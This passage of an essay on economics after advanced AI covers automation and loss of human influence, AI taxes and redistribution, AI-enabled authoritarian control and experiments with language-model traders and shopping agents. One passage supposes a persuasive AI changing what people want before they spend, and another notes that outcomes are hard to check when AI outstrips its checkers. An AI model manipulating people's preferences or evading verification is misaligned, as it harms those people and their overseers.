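Suppose the nine bread buyers each earned their $1 by working, and machines now do all the work. The nine have no money, so the machines spend all 100 hours on telescopes. If the machines become ten times as productive, the rich man gets 1,000 telescopes and there is still no bread. By the standard of consumption weighted by price, nothing has gone wrong, because the economy is perfectly aligned with its customers and the rich man is the only customer left.

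### Shares, benefits and votes

People could keep their influence without wages if they owned enough of the economy. The bottom half of American households now hold 2.3% of household wealth, so most of them would need to acquire shares or land before their wages fell.

Governments could also tax AI and share out the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, argues that such taxes might do less damage than taxes on people, because an AI may not want leisure and so may have no reason to work less. It adds that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

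Pensioners are good evidence for this reply, because they show that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Carvalho notes that poverty among old people in the United States fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and cites a study that attributes the whole fall to Social Security benefits. Few of these people worked, yet no government dared to abolish their pensions.

But the government that pays those pensions gets much of its money from taxing people's work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government living off taxes on AI would need its citizens less, even as most of them came to rely on it for their income. Redistribution would solve the economic problem, but everyone would then depend on the government continuing to behave well.

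*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, compares this future with countries that live off oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudis have comfortable government jobs and cheap fuel, but they can't vote out their king. This is a better warning than poverty, because it shows people can receive money without having much influence.

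Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. If AI wealth works like oil wealth, a country's institutions at the time the money arrives may matter most. This supports the advice in *Position* to pass the tax before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens.

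Voters may not ask for such a tax. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), workers whose jobs are at risk from automation tend to shift towards right-wing populist parties, many of which don't support wider benefits. Paying benefits to people who have lost out doesn't seem to prevent this. But these workers were a minority, and politics might be very different if most voters had lost their jobs.

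Kulveit and colleagues also claim that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this needs a separate argument, because people who have very little influence are permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain it. A country that failed to tax AI in time could still tax it later, as long as its government still had to obey the voters.

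### Money with strings attached

The second welfare theorem seems to offer a simple plan for an automated economy, which is to share out the wealth and then let people trade. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks whether this would still work if some AI systems had interests of their own. Perrier takes no position on whether they will have such interests, but lists seven conditions that the usual proof would need.

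Judging whether a market outcome is efficient requires a settled list of whose welfare counts. Suppose a power company could take electricity from an AI program and give it to a household. If the program doesn't count, this helps the household without making anyone who counts worse off. If the program does count, the change may make it worse off, and the original outcome might already have been efficient. The list is even harder to settle when programs can copy themselves. If every program that counted received a basic income, for example, an owner might make a million copies and collect a million incomes.

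Money also can't replace some rights. If a program had a right not to be rewritten, and no payment could make up for losing it, the law would have to protect that right directly rather than give the program a larger budget.

Another condition is that AI doesn't manipulate what people want, which matters even if AI systems have no interests of their own. If a government gives everyone $1,000 and a persuasive AI changes what they want before they spend it, they all buy what they now prefer at market prices, but the result isn't the one the government was aiming for. Perrier calls this a manipulation externality. Unlike pollution, it damages the preferences that economists use to decide what counts as harm.

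The other conditions include a way to check that the outcome is what it appears to be, which is difficult if the AI systems are more capable than the people checking. Perrier's theorem shows only that the standard method fails without these conditions, so some other method might succeed. It doesn't show how likely the conditions are to fail, but it does show that an equal basic income might not be enough to make an automated market serve people.

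### A ruler who needs fewer people

In March 1920, rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Millions of workers went on strike, many civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this sort of restraint. It could generate the income that a government taxes, replace many of its police and soldiers, and monitor people closely enough for the government to stop a protest before it grew.

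Suppose a king takes a fifth of a national income of 100, and people do 90% of the work. A general strike would cost him 18, so he would drop a plan worth 5 to him if it would cause a strike. If machines did 95% of the work, the strike would cost him only 1, and he would go ahead with the plan even though his goals hadn't changed.

Carvalho cites empirical research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helped them reduce later unrest. China also exports the technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that help governments behave in authoritarian ways, and found the same features, such as huge centralised databases and gaps in oversight, under very different kinds of government. Many of these systems weren't especially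 accurate or advanced, so a ruler doesn't need to wait for better AI.

Employees would have less power to restrain business owners too. OpenAI's employees persuaded its president to withdraw a $25 million political gift, presumably because he needed them. He would have less reason to listen if AI did their jobs.

But a ruler who replaces people with machines needs someone to supply the machines. Carvalho reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92% of the world's advanced processors, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the equipment for printing them. A ruler with a robot army might therefore depend less on a million soldiers and more on a few suppliers. Those suppliers could refuse him, but they are much easier to bribe or seize than a million people.

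### A factory with no customers

Carvalho worries mainly about the people who control AI, and describes a worst case in which they take over much of the economy. In this scenario, governments want growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they relax the rules for AI companies and help to finance them. The companies can then raise money cheaply and buy power stations, chip makers and many of their own customers. Once a firm has replaced its staff with AI and has no one left who can do the work, its AI supplier can also raise prices until it takes most of the firm's profit.

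This part of the story holds only if a few companies stay far ahead. Carvalho accepts that cheap AI would weaken it, and says cheap AI became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could use.

Carvalho's other main argument applies even if AI is cheap. Rich people have always needed other people's labour, so they had reasons to support schools, hospitals and some democracy. In the nineteenth century, European elites also gave up some wealth and power because they feared strikes and revolts. If machines remove both the need for labour and the fear of strikes and revolts, he expects elites to have no incentive to pay for a basic income.

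Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays its workers, and uses the profit to buy food and hire gardeners, and the government taxes almost every step. With good enough AI, the family could make robots instead, and the robots could grow its food and look after its house. It would have no staff to go on strike, no customers to leave, and very few transactions to tax. Competition would not restrain the family either, because it would no longer be selling anything.

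Even a very rich family seems unlikely to become fully self-sufficient, because it couldn't easily make its own computer chips or cancer drugs. Carvalho suggests that rich families might trade such things among themselves. That market would coordinate their wants very well but give no weight to anyone else's.

He presents all this as an unlikely extreme and also describes happier outcomes. To avoid the extreme, he wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy anyone controls, even when consumer prices are low. He also suggests choosing some legislators at random from the population, because they would have no campaigns for donors to fund.

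### One planner or millions of agents

Some economists think AI will leave markets as decentralised as ever. In Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order*, the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes an article by Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke, who repeat the objection that a planner's computer can't collect prices that only trading creates.

Tabarrok adds that millions of AI agents will buy and sell, and each will have to allow for what the others might do. More computing power therefore makes the economy harder to predict as well as making a central planner more capable. He expects no AI to be far enough ahead of the rest to plan for them all.

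This is a good objection to Lange's idea that a computer could replace the market, but it depends on the agents differing from one another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through direct software connections in 2025. A million agents that run on three companies' models may make the same mistakes at the same time, and a government can control three companies more easily than a million traders.

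Decentralisation also doesn't protect people who have no money. Kulveit and colleagues never assume a central planner. Tabarrok's millions of agents would bid on behalf of their owners, so the man who wanted telescopes could have 91 agents bidding for every one that a bread buyer had.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has warned about using AI for central planning. *Power and Progress* (2023), his book with Simon Johnson, gives reasons to worry about who would do the planning. As Carvalho summarises it, employers can use AI to monitor workers more closely and push down their wages, and states can use it for censorship. A ruler might choose planning for this kind of control even if it produced fewer goods than a market would, and he could stop a critic from buying a train ticket without being able to predict the whole economy.

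### How AI agents trade

Vernon Smith's students found the right price without knowing what it was. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated his first experiment with language models in place of the students. There were eleven buyers and eleven sellers, and the predicted price was again $2.00. In each of five rounds, the program running the market picked traders at random, up to 300 times, and let them make an offer. The researchers ran the experiment ten times with each model. These are the averages for the last round:

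| Traders | Trades (prediction: 6) | Price | Typical gap from $2.00 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

All three models did worse than the students, and the smallest model did best of the three. The larger models seem to have bargained too hard. Most improved offers beat the previous one by one cent, and GPT-5.4 usually didn't trade until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed. The round often ended first, so traders who could have made a profit got nothing. More time might have helped. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether larger models are generally worse.

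Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved about 99% efficiency in a different market. They had no strategy, so they didn't hold out for a better price. More intelligent traders therefore don't necessarily make a market more efficient, at least under rules that people designed for human traders.

Better rules can improve how AI agents pair up. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that formal matching procedures produced much better results than free negotiation. In one standard procedure, each agent applies to its favourite partner. Each partner provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. The paper calls such rules indispensable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from small markets with simple preferences.

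*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, in which AI agents shopped for simulated customers. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. Her agent had to search for restaurants, question their AI agents and place an order. A suitable meal was worth twice its average price to her, and an unsuitable one was worth nothing. If the average price was $11, a suitable meal for $9 left her $13 better off, but a $9 meal with no live music left her $9 worse off.

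When the search tool showed only the top three matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with an ordinary search tool, though most commercial models still did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a setting that limited its reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants no matter how many they saw.

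The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may shop more carefully. If they don't, a company with the fastest agents could keep its customers while selling worse food, and its owner would have less to fear from better restaurants.
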